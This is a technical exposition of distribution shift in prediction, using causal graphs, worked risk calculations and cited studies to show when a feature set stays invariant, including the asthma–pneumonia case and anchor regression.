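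W is not safe by itself. Without X in the model, the path C → X → Y is open, and P(Y | W) changes for the same reason that P(Y | Z) changes when only X is shifted. The average of Y has moved, and a model that uses only W cannot adjust for this. A feature that the intervention did not change can therefore be unsafe unless the model also includes certain other features.

In the skin cancer example of Kostin and colleagues, the symptom whose status is uncertain could serve as W. If the difference between the populations does not affect this symptom, a model that uses it together with the causes is invariant and can predict much better than a model that uses only the causes. Otherwise the modeller must use the causes alone. In the tocilizumab studies, procalcitonin came close to serving as W, because the drug affected it much less than it affected CRP.

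### A direct cause with a hidden confounder

A direct cause can also fail when the intervention leaves the equation for Y unchanged. Let U be an unmeasured variable that affects both X and Y:

```
U = N_U
X = U + N_X + δC
Y = X + U + N_Y
```

All the noise variances are 1, and the intervention shifts only X.

In the source domain, U and N_X contribute equally to X, so cases with X = 2 have an average U of 1. The best prediction of Y is therefore X plus half of X. Its risk is 1.5, of which 0.5 comes from the remaining uncertainty about U and 1 from N_Y. In the target domain, an amount δ of every X comes from the intervention and carries no information about U, so the average of U given X is (X − δ)/2:

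```
E[Y | X, C = 0] = 1.5X
E[Y | X, C = 1] = 1.5X − 0.5δ
```

The source predictor is too high by 0.5δ in every case, and its target risk is 1.5 + 0.25δ².

Conditioning on X opens the path C → X ← U → Y, because X is a collider on it. Omitting X leaves the path C → X → Y open. So no set of measured variables separates C from Y, although {X, U} would if U were measured.

*Causation, Prediction, and Search* contains an older version of the example with a hard intervention. A hidden variable V is 0 or 1 equally often, X equals V, and Y is the sum of X, V and an independent term with mean 1.5. Among cases observed with X = 1, V is always 1 and Y averages 3.5. If an intervention sets X to 1 in every case, V is still 0 in half of them, so Y averages 3.

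In both examples, one extra unit of X adds one unit to Y, both before and after the intervention. The fitted coefficient of 1.5 in the Gaussian example mixes this effect with the information X contains about U, which the intervention makes unreliable. A modeller who knew the effect could predict Y by X itself, with error U + N_Y. This error has mean zero and variance 2 in both domains, so the risk would be 2 however large the shift. In the target domain, that is lower than the source predictor's risk once δ exceeds about 1.41. But a regression on source data returns 1.5 however many cases there are, and finding the coefficient of 1 takes an experiment on X or other outside knowledge.

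The distribution of the hidden variable U may also change between domains, which adds the path C → U → Y. Reddy and colleagues offer such changes as an explanation of benchmark results. They simulate several environments that differ in the average of U. Y rises with X within each environment, but in a regression on the pooled data, Y falls as X rises, an instance of Simpson's paradox.

An unmeasured cause of Y does no harm if it is unrelated to the features and has the same distribution in both domains. The noise N_Y in the running example stands for many such causes. Tople and colleagues' condition that all causes be measured is therefore stricter than necessary. But a modeller usually cannot tell from source data whether an unmeasured cause is harmless.

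### Asthma in pneumonia records

*An evaluation of machine-learning methods for predicting pneumonia mortality* (Cooper, Aliferis and colleagues, 1997) compared eight kinds of model for identifying pneumonia patients whom doctors could safely treat at home. The study used the records of 14,199 patients from 78 American hospitals, 9,847 of them for training and the rest for testing. The features were 46 findings from around the time of admission, including whether the patient had asthma. The models did well by the usual standard. Among the 30% of test patients that a model rated most likely to survive, fewer than 1.5% died.

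*Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes a program that learned a rule linking asthma to a lower risk of death from pneumonia. The pattern was real because hospitals usually sent pneumonia patients with asthma straight to intensive care, where treatment worked so well that their death rate fell below the average. A hospital that used the rule to decide whom to send home would withdraw the treatment that had made these patients low-risk.

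Asthma affects the outcome in two ways, by making pneumonia more dangerous and by leading doctors to treat it more intensively:

```
asthma → death
asthma → treatment → death
```

A new treatment policy adds an arrow from C to treatment. The models used only admission findings, so no feature set available to them could block the path C → treatment → death. Relative to these features, a change in treatment is equivalent to an intervention on Y. Magliacane and colleagues point out that their assumption of no arrow from C to Y is easier to satisfy when researchers measure more of the relevant variables, and here treatment was missing. Choosing only causes would not have avoided the problem, because asthma is a cause of the outcome.

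Ambrosino, Buchanan and colleagues (1995) had recognised the general difficulty in *The Use of Misclassification Costs To Learn Rule-based Decision Support Models*, which used the same records. All the patients in the data were inpatients. The researchers wrote that any model trained on these patients assumes that hospital patients with a very low death rate would not die more often if treated at home. This is an invariance assumption, and they planned to test it using a study that included outpatients.

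The inpatient records cannot show how patients with asthma would have fared at home. The claim that their risk would have been much higher is based on medical judgement and on what was known about their treatment. It was strong enough to influence the choice of model. Caruana and colleagues report that the researchers rejected neural networks, the most accurate models, because these had presumably learned the asthma pattern too and might contain others that nobody could see. They preferred logistic regression because they could find the asthma coefficient and change it.

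Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues fitted a newer kind of model, which graphs each feature's contribution, to the same records. Asthma again lowered the predicted risk, as did chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain. The researchers suspect that patients with these conditions also received earlier or more aggressive care. They suggest deleting the asthma term or redrawing its graph by hand so that asthma raises the risk. Removing asthma from the data and refitting the model would be a weaker remedy, because asthma would still affect outcomes through treatment, and related findings such as wheezing could pick up part of its association with lower risk.

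### The general rule

A theorem in *Causation, Prediction, and Search* covers all these cases. It requires the causal graph from before the intervention and a list of the variables whose equations the intervention changes. Y must not be on the list. A feature set S is then invariant if every variable V on the list meets the condition that applies to it:

- If V is in S, its parents do not include Y or any variable outside S that has an open path to Y given S.
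- If V is not in S, either S blocks every path between V and Y, or V has no direct or indirect effect on Y or on any feature in S.

In the running example, {X, Z} fails when Z is shifted because Y is a parent of Z. With the hidden confounder U, {X} fails because U is a parent of X and has an open path to Y. The pneumonia models fail because treatment is outside the feature set and has an open causal path to death. {X, W} passes because X has no parents and Z affects neither Y nor W.

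If there are no hidden confounders and the equation for Y is unchanged, there is a simpler way to find the largest separating set. According to Kostin and colleagues, one starts with all the features and removes the children of Y that the intervention changed, along with all their descendants. With unlimited data, no other separating set predicts better. With hidden confounders, d features can have as many as 2^(d/4) competing sets, none of which contains another. For 40 features, that is 1,024 sets.

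Whether a feature is safe therefore depends on the other features in the model, on the graph and on where the intervention acts. Source data may reveal some of the graph, but Kostin and colleagues stress that source data alone cannot establish that a feature set is invariant. Pearl and Bareinboim note that leaving out an arrow from the domain node to a variable means assuming that the variable's mechanism is the same in both domains.

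## How large the error can get, and why more data does not help

A predictor trained in the source domain can mispredict Y in the target domain because Y is noisy, because the model lacks useful features, or because its features now relate to Y differently. Noise and missing features also cause error in the source domain, and their combined error never exceeds the variance of Y. The error from a changed relation has no such limit, and collecting more source data does not correct it.

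### Transfer bias and incomplete-information bias

Magliacane and colleagues compare two predictions for the same target case. One is the prediction that the modeller makes, which uses the features in S and the relation found in source data. The other is the best prediction that anyone could make in the target domain from all the measured features. They split the difference between the two in this way:

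```
transfer bias               = E[Y | S, C = 1]   − E[Y | S, C = 0]
incomplete-information bias = E[Y | all, C = 1] − E[Y | S, C = 1]
total bias                  = E[Y | all, C = 1] − E[Y | S, C = 0]
```

For a fixed set of features, the transfer bias comes from using the source relation instead of the target relation. The incomplete-information bias comes from leaving features out, and would remain even if the modeller knew the target relation exactly.

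Both biases can differ from case to case. Suppose the intervention in the running example shifts Z by 2 and leaves X unchanged, and consider a target case with X = 1 and Z = 4. The best target prediction subtracts the shift from Z and applies the usual weights, which gives 0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × 2 = 1.8. A source model that uses only X predicts 1, so its transfer bias is zero and its incomplete-information bias is 0.8. A source model that uses only Z predicts 3.56, while the best target prediction from Z alone is 1.78. Its transfer bias is −1.78 and its incomplete-information bias is 0.02.

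For squared error, the sum of biases leads to a sum of risks. The error of the source predictor in a target case is the noise, Y − E[Y | all, C = 1], plus the two biases. Squaring this gives three squares and three cross terms, and the cross terms average to zero:

- Among target cases with the same values of all the features, both biases are constant and the noise averages to zero. The products of the noise with the biases therefore vanish.
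- Among target cases with the same values of S, the transfer bias is constant. The incomplete-information bias averages to zero, because the average of the full-feature predictions over these cases is the best prediction from S. So the product of the two biases vanishes as well.

What remains, with every average taken over the target domain, is

```
target risk = average squared noise
            + average squared incomplete-information bias
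            + average squared transfer bias
```

In a single case the biases can have opposite signs and partly cancel, but they cannot do so in the risk.

The noise and the incomplete-information bias add up to the average variance of Y among target cases with the same S. This sum cannot exceed the overall variance of Y in the target domain, which is the risk of ignoring every feature and always predicting the correct target average. Leaving out a feature can therefore make a model at worst as inaccurate as that constant prediction, while transfer bias can make it far less accurate.

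### Target risks in the running example

If the intervention shifts Z by δ and leaves X unchanged, so that a = 0, the best target prediction from both features is 0.2X + 0.8(Z − δ). The source model predicts 0.2X + 0.8Z, which is too high by 0.8δ in every case. The model that uses only Z gives Z a weight of 0.889 and is too high by 0.889δ.

| Feature set | Noise | Squared incomplete-information bias | Squared transfer bias | Target risk |
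|---|---|---|---|---|
| {X} | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0 | 1 |
| {Z} | 0.2 | 0.022 | 0.790δ² | 0.222 + 0.790δ² |
| {X, Z} | 0.2 | 0 | 0.64δ² | 0.2 + 0.64δ² |

At δ = 0 these are the source risks. At δ = 2, which is a third more than the standard deviation of Z, the risk of {X, Z} is 2.76 and that of {Z} is 3.38. Predicting the average of Y for everyone has a risk of 2, so both models are now worse than a model with no features. At δ = 10 their risks are 64.2 and 79.2. The risk of {X} is 1 at every δ, although {X, Z} is still better when the shift is small.

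If the intervention also shifts X, the risks of {X} and {X, Z} do not change, because a model that includes X accounts for the resulting change in Y.

Interventions other than an additive shift can also produce a large error. Suppose the intervention replaces Z with a random number that has the same mean and variance as before. Z then contains no information about Y, and the best target prediction is X, with a risk of 1. The source model with both features still gives Z a weight of 0.8. Its transfer bias is 0.8(X − Z), whose average square is 0.64 × (1 + 2.25) = 2.08, so its risk is 3.08. This too is worse than predicting the average. A modeller who compared the distribution of each feature before and after the intervention would find no difference, because only the covariance between X and Z has changed, from 1 to 0.

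If the intervention reverses the mechanism, so that Z = −Y + N_Z, the risk of {X, Z} is 5.96. X and Z together are still as informative about Y as before, and anyone who knew of the reversal could reduce the risk to 0.2 by changing the sign of Z.

A very low source risk does not guarantee a low target risk. In a proof, Magliacane and colleagues mention an effect that is almost an exact copy of Y in the source domain but has a drastically different distribution in the target domain. Z becomes such a copy as its noise variance v shrinks. The source risk of {X, Z} is v/(1 + v) and the weight on Z is 1/(1 + v). With v = 0.01, the source risk is about 0.01 and the weight is 0.99, so nearly the whole shift passes into the prediction. A shift of 2 then gives a target risk of 3.93, compared with 2.76 when Z was noisier, so the same shift does more damage when Z fits better in the source domain.

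Chen and Bühlmann (2020), in *Domain adaptation under structural causal models*, derive a formula for any number of features, provided that all of them are effects of Y, the model is linear, and the intervention adds constants to the features' equations but not to Y's. Let b be the list of direct effects of Y on the features, Σ the covariance matrix of the features' noise, σ² the variance of Y, and d the list of shifts. The target risk of a least-squares model fitted to unlimited source data is

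```
σ² / (1 + q)  +  (σ² · bᵀΣ⁻¹d)² / (1 + q)²      where q = σ² · bᵀΣ⁻¹b
```

In the running example with Z alone, b = 1, σ² = 2 and Σ = 0.25, so q = 8. The formula then gives 2/9 + (8δ/9)², which matches the table. With several features, the error depends on a weighted sum of the shifts. A shift in an effect with little noise counts for more than the same shift in a noisy one. Shifts in opposite directions can cancel, so a large intervention does not always do harm. In one of the paper's examples, which has three features, the constant in each feature's equation changes from 1 to −1, and the source model's risk rises from 0.04 to 2.6, a factor of 65.

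A model that leaves out every effect of Y can still have unbounded error. Kostin and colleagues study an example in which Y is the sum of two independent causes and noise, and also has two effects. All the noise variances are 1. The intervention shifts both causes and one of the effects by t. A model with all four features gives the shifted effect a weight of one third, and its target risk is 1/3 + t²/9. A model with both causes and no effects has a risk of 1 at any t, and adding the unshifted effect lowers this to 1/2. A model with only one of the causes has a risk of 2 + t², which is also unbounded, because the shift in the other cause moves Y by t and the model misses this change entirely.

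### Unlimited source data

Magliacane and colleagues say that predictions from a non-separating set may be arbitrarily bad "even in the infinite-sample limit". Their argument has three premises:

1. As the source sample grows, the fitted predictor converges to E[Y | S, C = 0].
2. The intervention changes the relation between Y and S, so that E[Y | S, C = 1] is a different function.
3. Nothing limits the size of this change.

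The first two premises imply that the target risk converges to the lowest risk possible with S plus the average squared transfer bias. More source data does not reduce the transfer bias, because its definition does not involve sample size. The third premise implies that for any level of error, there is an intervention under which the error is larger.

Here are the expected risks for δ = 10 when the modeller fits the coefficients by least squares, without an intercept, to a limited number of source cases.

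| Source cases | {X, Z} in source | {X, Z} in target | {X} in target |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.224 | 65.2 | 1.056 |
| 100 | 0.204 | 64.4 | 1.010 |
| 1,000 | 0.200 | 64.2 | 1.001 |
| Unlimited | 0.2 | 64.2 | 1 |

Increasing the sample from 20 cases to an unlimited number lowers the target risk of 65 by about 1. The rest of the risk comes from a coefficient of 0.8 on Z, which is correct for the source domain, so more source data would only make the estimate of that coefficient more precise.

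The first premise requires a method flexible enough to fit the source regression function. A neural network trained on enough data would satisfy it, and so does linear regression in the running example. A less flexible method converges to some other function, which also depends only on the source distribution. The conclusion would not apply to a method that happened to give Z little weight, for instance because it heavily penalized large coefficients. But the modeller would have no reason to choose such a penalty from source data, since it makes the source fit worse.

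The second premise is a claim about the graph and the intervention. It fails for {X} in the running example. It can also fail for {Z} if shifts in X and Z happen to cancel.

The third premise is the most open to dispute, because real interventions have limits. A drug can lower a blood protein only to zero. But the limit cannot be learned from the source data, and in some settings there is reason to expect changes larger than any on record. *The Role of Causal Features in Strategic Classification for Robustness and Alignment* (Góis, Hegde and colleagues, 2026) studies people who change their features to get a favourable decision. For example, education might predict loan repayment only because both depend on socioeconomic status. If a bank's model then uses education to approve loans, the model itself causes the intervention, because applicants now have a reason to acquire qualifications that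 do not make them more likely to repay. Applicants with a lot to gain will change their education more than anyone in the historical data did.

A well-known bound in learning theory also separates what the source sample size can improve from what it cannot. Kouw and Loog (2019), in *A review of domain adaptation without target labels*, present it for classifiers. The bound concerns how much more often the source classifier errs in the target domain than the best target classifier does. It is the sum of three terms:

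- twice the combined source and target error of the best single classifier for both domains;
- a measure of how different the domains are, based on how often pairs of classifiers disagree in each;
- a term for the limited source sample, which falls to zero as the sample grows.

For a linear classifier with two features and 95% confidence, the sampling term is about 2.6 with 100 source cases, which is uninformative because an error rate cannot exceed 1. With a million cases it falls to about 0.04, but the other two terms do not change. Since this is an upper bound, it does not prove that the error remains large, but the calculation for the running example does because it gives the exact risk.

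### The same source data from a different graph

A modeller might hope that a large enough source sample would at least give some warning. The running example shows why it need not. Reverse its arrows to get the chain Z → Y → X, with the equations

```
Z = M_Z
Y = 0.889 Z + M_Y
X = 0.5 Y + M_X
```

and independent Gaussian noises of variance 2.25, 0.222 and 0.5. The variance of Y is 0.790 × 2.25 + 0.222 = 2, as before. The variance of X is 0.25 × 2 + 0.5 = 1, and the covariance of X and Z is 0.5 × 0.889 × 2.25 = 1, also as before. The remaining entries match too. Since all the variables are Gaussian with mean zero, the two chains give exactly the same source distribution, and no source sample can favour one over the other.

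The target domains differ, however. In the reversed chain, Z is the cause of Y. When an intervention shifts Z by δ, Y follows, and the source relation between them stays correct. A model that uses only X misses part of the movement in Y, and its risk is 1 + 0.198δ². These are the risks at δ = 10:

| Feature set | Source risk, either chain | Target risk, X → Y → Z | Target risk, Z → Y → X |
|---|---|---|---|
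| {X} | 1 | 1 | 20.8 |
| {Z} | 0.222 | 79.2 | 0.222 |
| {X, Z} | 0.2 | 64.2 | 0.2 |

If the intervention shifts X as well, {X, Z} also loses its invariance in the reversed chain, because X is now a shifted effect. {Z} remains safe and {X} unsafe, the opposite of the original chain.

The result does not depend on the noise being Gaussian. The reversed chain Z → Y → X can produce any joint distribution that X → Y → Z can, if its equations may take any form. Telling the two chains apart requires an assumption about the form of the equations, an experiment, or knowledge of the subject, such as which variable came first in time.

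Dropping the best predictor as a precaution can also increase the error, because that predictor is sometimes a cause of the outcome. In the reversed chain, dropping Z raises the target risk from 0.2 to 20.8.

### When the outcome is bounded

Squared error can grow without limit when the outcome can take any value, but many outcomes are bounded. If Y lies between 0 and 1 and the modeller keeps the predictions in that range, the squared error is at most 1. For a yes-or-no outcome, the error rate cannot exceed 100%.

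A classifier chosen for its accuracy in the source domain can be wrong in almost every target case. Suppose that X, Y and Z each take the values 0 and 1 equally often and form the chain X → Y → Z. In the source domain, X agrees with Y in 75% of cases and Z agrees with Y in 95%. When X and Z disagree, Z matches Y about 86% of the time, so the best classifier from both features always predicts that Y equals Z. It is wrong in 5% of source cases. If an intervention replaces Z with a fair coin toss, the classifier is wrong in 50% of cases, no better than guessing. If the intervention reverses Z, so that it agrees with Y only 5% of the time, the classifier is wrong in 95% of cases. A classifier that predicts that Y equals X is wrong in 25% of cases in the source domain and under both interventions.

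Yi, Wang and colleagues (2022) prove a general statement of this kind for bounded losses in *Breaking Correlation Shift via Conditional Invariant Regularizer*. They consider an attribute that is correlated with the class but does not cause it, such as sex when the task is to recognise hair colour in photographs of celebrities. If most men in the training photographs have dark hair, a model may misclassify blond men. Yi and colleagues let the correlation between attribute and class change, but hold fixed the frequency of each class and the distribution of inputs for a given class and attribute. They show that the model with the lowest possible expected risk on the training distribution can be nearly perfect there and still fail on the changed distribution. Unlimited data would not prevent this failure, because the result concerns the exact minimiser of the expected risk, not a model fitted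 to a sample.

A loss can be unbounded even when the outcome is bounded. Cross-entropy, which many classifiers minimise in training, is the average negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the actual outcome. In the 95% example, a model that uses only Z has a cross-entropy of 0.20 in the source domain, 1.52 if Z becomes a coin toss and 2.85 if Z is reversed. Giving both outcomes a probability of one half results in 0.69. Had Z agreed with Y in 99.99% of source cases, the source loss would have been 0.001 and the loss after the coin toss 4.61. The loss after the coin toss grows without limit as the agreement in the source domain approaches 100%. Góis and colleagues show that the cross-entropy after a change of domain also splits into a term for the bias and a term for the features that the classifier leaves out, so the trade-off between the two does not depend on using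 squared error.

Whether the cap matters in practice depends on how harmful the errors are. A screening test that is wrong in half of all cases has a bounded loss, but no hospital would want to use it.

### What unlabelled target data can add

In Magliacane and colleagues' task, the modeller also has target data on X and Z, but not on Y. The modeller can use these data to detect a shift and, under the right assumptions, correct for it.

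Suppose the modeller knows that the graph is X → Y → Z, and that the intervention added constants to the equations for X and Z but left the equation for Y alone. The difference Z − X then averages zero in the source domain and δ in the target domain, however much X shifted. The modeller can therefore estimate δ from unlabelled target cases, subtract it from Z and apply the source model. With m target cases and unlimited source data, the expected risk is 0.2 + 0.8/m, regardless of the size of the shift. With a hundred target cases, the expected risk is 0.208, compared with 1 for {X}.

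Now remove the assumption that the equation for Y is unchanged. If the intervention adds δ to Y's equation and not to Z's, Z again rises by δ, because it follows Y. X stays the same. The joint distribution of X and Z in the target domain is identical in the two situations, but the best predictions are not:

```
shift in Z's equation:   0.2X + 0.8Z − 0.8δ
shift in Y's equation:   0.2X + 0.8Z + 0.2δ
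```

The best predictions in the two situations differ by δ in every case. Any prediction is therefore at least δ/2 away from one of them, and any prediction rule has a risk of at least 0.2 + 0.25δ² in one of the two situations. This bound holds for any number of source cases and unlabelled target cases.

| Predictor | Risk if Z's equation shifted | Risk if Y's equation shifted |
|---|---|---|
| Source model, uncorrected | 0.2 + 0.64δ² | 0.2 + 0.04δ² |
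| Source model, δ subtracted from Z | 0.2 | 0.2 + δ² |
| Halfway between the two best predictions | 0.2 + 0.25δ² | 0.2 + 0.25δ² |
| X alone | 1 | 1 + δ² |

The correction that works perfectly for a shift in Z does the most harm when Y has shifted, since it removes a real change in the outcome. Using X alone is no safer then, because the guarantee for {X} assumes that the intervention does not act on Y directly, and the target data on X and Z cannot confirm this. Even a few target cases with Y known would help distinguish a shift in Z from a shift in Y.

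Chen and Bühlmann give a similar example in which Y has a single effect, whose average in the target domain is 3. Three combinations of shifts in Y and in the effect produce that average, and each implies a different prediction. They also test a correction called domain invariant projection, which in its simplest form fits the source data while requiring the average prediction to be the same in both domains. In their example of three effects shifted from 1 to −1, the correction lowers the target risk from 2.6 to 0.086. In another example, none of the features are effects of Y, two are its causes, and the average of Y shifts by 4. The source model was already right, with a risk of 0.2, and forcing the average prediction to stay the same raises the risk to 16.3. In an example where the intervention acts on both Y and its effects, the correction raises the risk from 0.2 to 4.07. Someone who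 applied it without knowing the direction of the causal arrows, or whether the intervention affected Y, could not tell which of these results to expect.

Ben David, Lu and colleagues (2010) show in *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation* that no learning algorithm with labelled source data and unlabelled target data is guaranteed to succeed under the covariate shift assumption alone. The feature distributions must also be similar in the two domains, and some classifier in the class under consideration must do well in both. They also describe pairs of tasks that look the same in all the available data, yet reweighting the source cases to resemble the target cases greatly improves learning in one task and badly damages it in the other.

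*Adapting, Fast and Slow* (2025) shows that, in a model with one feature, source data may be uninformative about Y if the mechanism for Y can change freely, even when the modeller knows which mechanisms changed.

Ben-David and Urner prove in *On the Hardness of Domain Adaptation* that unlabelled target cases can still help in some settings, where they can make up most of the large sample that the task requires. Those settings require strong assumptions about how the domains are related. Kouw and Loog conclude from their review that every adaptive classifier relies on some such condition, so each one fails on some problem.

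### When the risk of an invariant set changes

An invariant set S has no transfer bias, so by the decomposition its target risk is the variance of Y given S, averaged over the target cases. Its source risk is the same variance averaged over the source cases. The two risks are equal in the linear models of Kostin and colleagues, where the variance is constant, but not in the earlier example where the noise in Y grows with X and the risk of {X} rises from 1 to 1 + a².

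This increase is also unbounded, but it differs from transfer bias in two respects. No other predictor based on X could avoid it, because the source model is already the best one in the target domain. The modeller can also estimate it in advance, because the variance of Y depends on X in the same way in both domains. That relationship can be estimated from source data and averaged over the known target values of X. For a shift of 3, this gives a risk of 10. However, the estimate requires enough source data in the range of the target values, and only about one source case in 740 has an X above 3.

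With a limited source sample, a shift in X also magnifies errors in the estimated coefficient. Magliacane and colleagues acknowledge this in a footnote. In the running example, where the variance of Y given X is 1, the expected target risk of {X} with n source cases is

```
1 + (1 + a²)/(n − 2)
```

For a = 3, this is 1.56 with 20 cases and 1.01 with 1,000. A larger source sample does help here, because the coefficient estimated from it is also correct for the target domain.

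## How strong the shift must be before caution pays

When the intervention in the running example shifts Z by δ, the model with both features, {X, Z}, has a target risk of 0.2 + 0.64δ², and the model with only the cause, X, has a risk of 1. These risks are equal at δ² = 1.25, so {X, Z} predicts better until the shift exceeds about 1.12, or three quarters of the standard deviation of Z. The risk of {X, Z} grows without limit as the shift grows, but that alone is no reason to drop Z if the shift is likely to be mild.

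If the noise in Z has variance v instead of 0.25, the risk of {X, Z} is v/(1 + v) + δ²/(1 + v)². This reaches 1 at δ = √(1 + v), the standard deviation of Z among cases with the same X. Dropping Z therefore lowers the risk only if the shift is larger than that standard deviation.

The modeller rarely knows δ, but the expected risk depends only on the average of δ², so a large shift can justify caution even when it is unlikely. If Z has a one-in-eighty chance of shifting by 10 and otherwise does not shift, that average is 1.25 and the two models are equally good.

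Similar arithmetic applies when the mechanism changes. Suppose Z = cY + N_Z, with c = 1 in the source domain and c varying around 1 in possible target domains. The average target risk of {X, Z} is then 0.2 plus 1.28 times the variance of c, so {X} is better on average once the standard deviation of c exceeds 0.79. Rojas-Carulla, Schölkopf and colleagues (2018) prove a related result in *Invariant Models for Causal Transfer Learning* for a model fitted to pooled data from several source domains. If c averages zero across domains, the invariant set does at least as well on average as the pooled model, however little c varies. If c has a nonzero average, they can guarantee this only when c varies enough.

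### The worst case over unrestricted interventions

A modeller with no idea how large the shift will be may want the minimax predictor, which has the lowest worst-case risk over all possible target domains. According to Bühlmann's *Invariance, Causality and Robustness* (2018), the minimax linear predictor uses the causal coefficients if interventions on the features can be of any kind but do not change the mechanism for Y. These are the coefficients in the equation for Y, with zero for every feature that is not a parent of Y. *Causality-oriented robustness* (2023) associates this view with Bühlmann and with Meinshausen's *Causality from a Distributional Robustness Point of View* (2018), among others.

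The running example shows why the result holds. Take any predictor pX + qZ. Shifting Z by δ changes the predictor's average error by qδ. Shifting X by a also moves Y and Z by a, which changes the average error by (1 − p − q)a. If either q or 1 − p − q is nonzero, a large enough shift makes the risk as large as we like. Both are zero only when p = 1 and q = 0.

Rojas-Carulla and colleagues prove a version of this result for any invariant set S, without requiring large shifts. They show that the source regression on S is minimax over all target domains in which the distribution of Y given S is the same as in the source. In one of these domains, the other features are pure noise, so no predictor can beat the regression on S. The risk of that regression is the same in every domain because they also assume that Y is a linear function of S plus noise with a fixed distribution. In the running example,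 replacing Z with noise is enough to make {X} the best choice.

The minimax result for causal coefficients depends on three conditions.

**The equation for Y must not change.** If the intervention shifts Y itself, the causal coefficients do worse than the source model that uses both features, however large or small the shift is, as the earlier comparison showed.

**All the causes of Y must be measured.** In the earlier example with a hidden confounder U of X and Y, the causal coefficient of 1 is still minimax if an intervention can shift X without limit, because with any other coefficient the error grows with the shift. *A causal framework for distribution generalization* (Christiansen, Pfister and colleagues, 2020) extends the minimax result to models with hidden variables. *Causality and Generalizability* (2021) shows that a single intervention that removes the confounding, such as setting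 X at random, is enough to make the causal function minimax. Least squares on source data still does not recover the causal function.

The hidden variable U may also shift. If it shifts by t, the predictor X has a risk of 2 + t², and the source regression 1.5X has a risk of 1.5 + 0.25t², which is lower at every t. *Anchor regression* (Rothenhäusler, Meinshausen and colleagues, 2018) gives a similar example in which the true causal effect predicts worse than ordinary least squares however far the confounder shifts.

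The caution of causal coefficients is justified only if interventions on the features are unrestricted. If the modeller knows that the intervention does not act on certain features, or that its size is limited, these coefficients are more cautious than necessary.

### Effects that the intervention is known to spare

In the earlier example, where the intervention does not act on a second effect W, {X, W} is as safe as X alone and has a risk of only 0.2.

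Pfister, Williams and colleagues call the general form of such a set the stable blanket in *Stabilizing Variable Selection and Regression* (2019). The largest separating set leaves out the changed children of Y and their descendants, and the stable blanket is its smallest subset that makes the rest of that set uninformative about Y. It consists of Y's parents, Y's remaining children and those children's other parents. Pfister and colleagues prove that, if there are no hidden confounders and no intervention on Y, no other set whose regression function stays the same across domains predicts better. The stable blanket is the whole Markov blanket if the intervention acts on no features, and only Y's parents if it acts on all of them.

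Even the stable blanket is not always the best choice for a mild shift. The full model, which uses X, Z and W, has a risk of 0.111 + 0.198δ² and beats {X, W} until δ reaches 0.67. This crossover comes earlier than the 1.12 of the original example because W already contains much of the information in Z.

### Shifts of limited size

Suppose the modeller is confident that the shift in Z is at most D in either direction. For a predictor pX + qZ, the error in the target domain is

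```
Y − pX − qZ = (1 − p − q)X + (1 − q)N_Y − qN_Z − qδ
```

Choosing p = 1 − q removes the first term at no cost, and also protects against any shift in X. Writing b for the weight on Z, the risk is (1 − b)² + 0.25b² + b²δ². It is highest when δ is D or −D:

```
worst-case risk = (1 − b)² + (0.25 + D²)b²
```

Setting the derivative with respect to b to zero gives

```
b = 1/(1.25 + D²)      worst-case risk = (0.25 + D²)/(1.25 + D²)
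```

A possible shift of size D thus has the same effect on the best weight as extra noise of variance D² in Z.

| D | Weight on Z | Worst-case risk | Worst-case risk of {X, Z} | Worst-case risk of {X} | Risk if no shift occurs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 1 | 0.2 |
| 0.5 | 0.667 | 0.333 | 0.36 | 1 | 0.222 |
| 1 | 0.444 | 0.556 | 0.84 | 1 | 0.358 |
| 2 | 0.190 | 0.810 | 2.76 | 1 | 0.664 |
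| 10 | 0.010 | 0.990 | 64.2 | 1 | 0.980 |

For every D above zero, this predictor has a lower worst-case risk than either {X} or the source model with both features. When the shift has a known limit, it is therefore better to keep Z with a reduced weight than to keep it at full weight or drop it. At D = 0.5, reducing the weight adds almost no risk if no shift occurs. At D = 10, the predictor is nearly the same as X alone.

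The protection depends on the bound being roughly right. The reduced-weight predictor has lower risk than {X} as long as δ² is below 1.25 + 2D², which for D = 1 means a shift of up to about 1.8. At δ = 10 its risk is 20.1, less than a third of the risk of {X, Z} but twenty times that of {X}.

### Anchor regression

The modeller needs some basis for choosing the bound D. Rothenhäusler and colleagues' anchor regression uses variation within the source data as a guide. It requires an anchor, a recorded variable that nothing else in the system influences, such as the hospital, the time period or the experimental batch. Any differences in the features between source hospitals show which way future shifts may go.

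Let R be the prediction error, Y minus the prediction, and let P_A R be the part of R that is linearly predictable from the anchor A. When A is a label such as the hospital, P_A R is the average error in each hospital. Anchor regression chooses the coefficients that minimize

```
E[(R − P_A R)²] + γ · E[(P_A R)²]
```

The tuning parameter γ sets the penalty for errors that differ systematically between hospitals. With γ = 1, the two terms add up to the ordinary squared error, so the method is least squares. With γ = 0, it ignores differences between hospitals. As γ grows without limit, the method approaches instrumental variables regression, an older method that recovers the causal coefficients if the anchor affects Y only through the features.

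Suppose the running example has two source hospitals of equal size, and the equation for Z contains an extra constant of s in the first and −s in the second. With weights 1 − b and b, the average error is −bs in the first hospital and bs in the second. The objective becomes (1 − b)² + 0.25b² + γb²s², and the best weight on Z is 1/(1.25 + γs²). This weight gives the bounded-shift predictor with D = s√γ. If s = 0.5, γ = 4 protects against shifts of up to 1, and γ = 16 protects against shifts of up to 2.

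Rothenhäusler and colleagues prove that this holds for linear models in general. The objective equals the highest risk over all shifts that have the same directions as those the anchor produced in the source data and are up to √γ times as strong. If the anchor also acts on Y or on hidden variables, the guarantee covers shifts in those too.

The paper's main example has a hidden confounder H. The anchor A is 1 or −1, X = A + H + N_X, and Y = X + 2H + N_Y, where H and the noise terms N_X and N_Y each have variance 1. In the target domain, a constant t replaces A. These equations give the following risks.

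| Method | Coefficient on X | Target risk | Target risk at t = 1.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignoring differences between groups (γ = 0) | 2 | 3 + t² | 6.24 |
| Least squares (γ = 1) | 1.67 | 3.22 + 0.44t² | 4.66 |
| Anchor regression (γ = 5) | 1.29 | 4.02 + 0.08t² | 4.28 |
| Causal coefficient (γ → ∞) | 1 | 5 | 5 |

The causal coefficient beats least squares only when t exceeds 2, and beats anchor regression with γ = 5 only when t exceeds 3.46.

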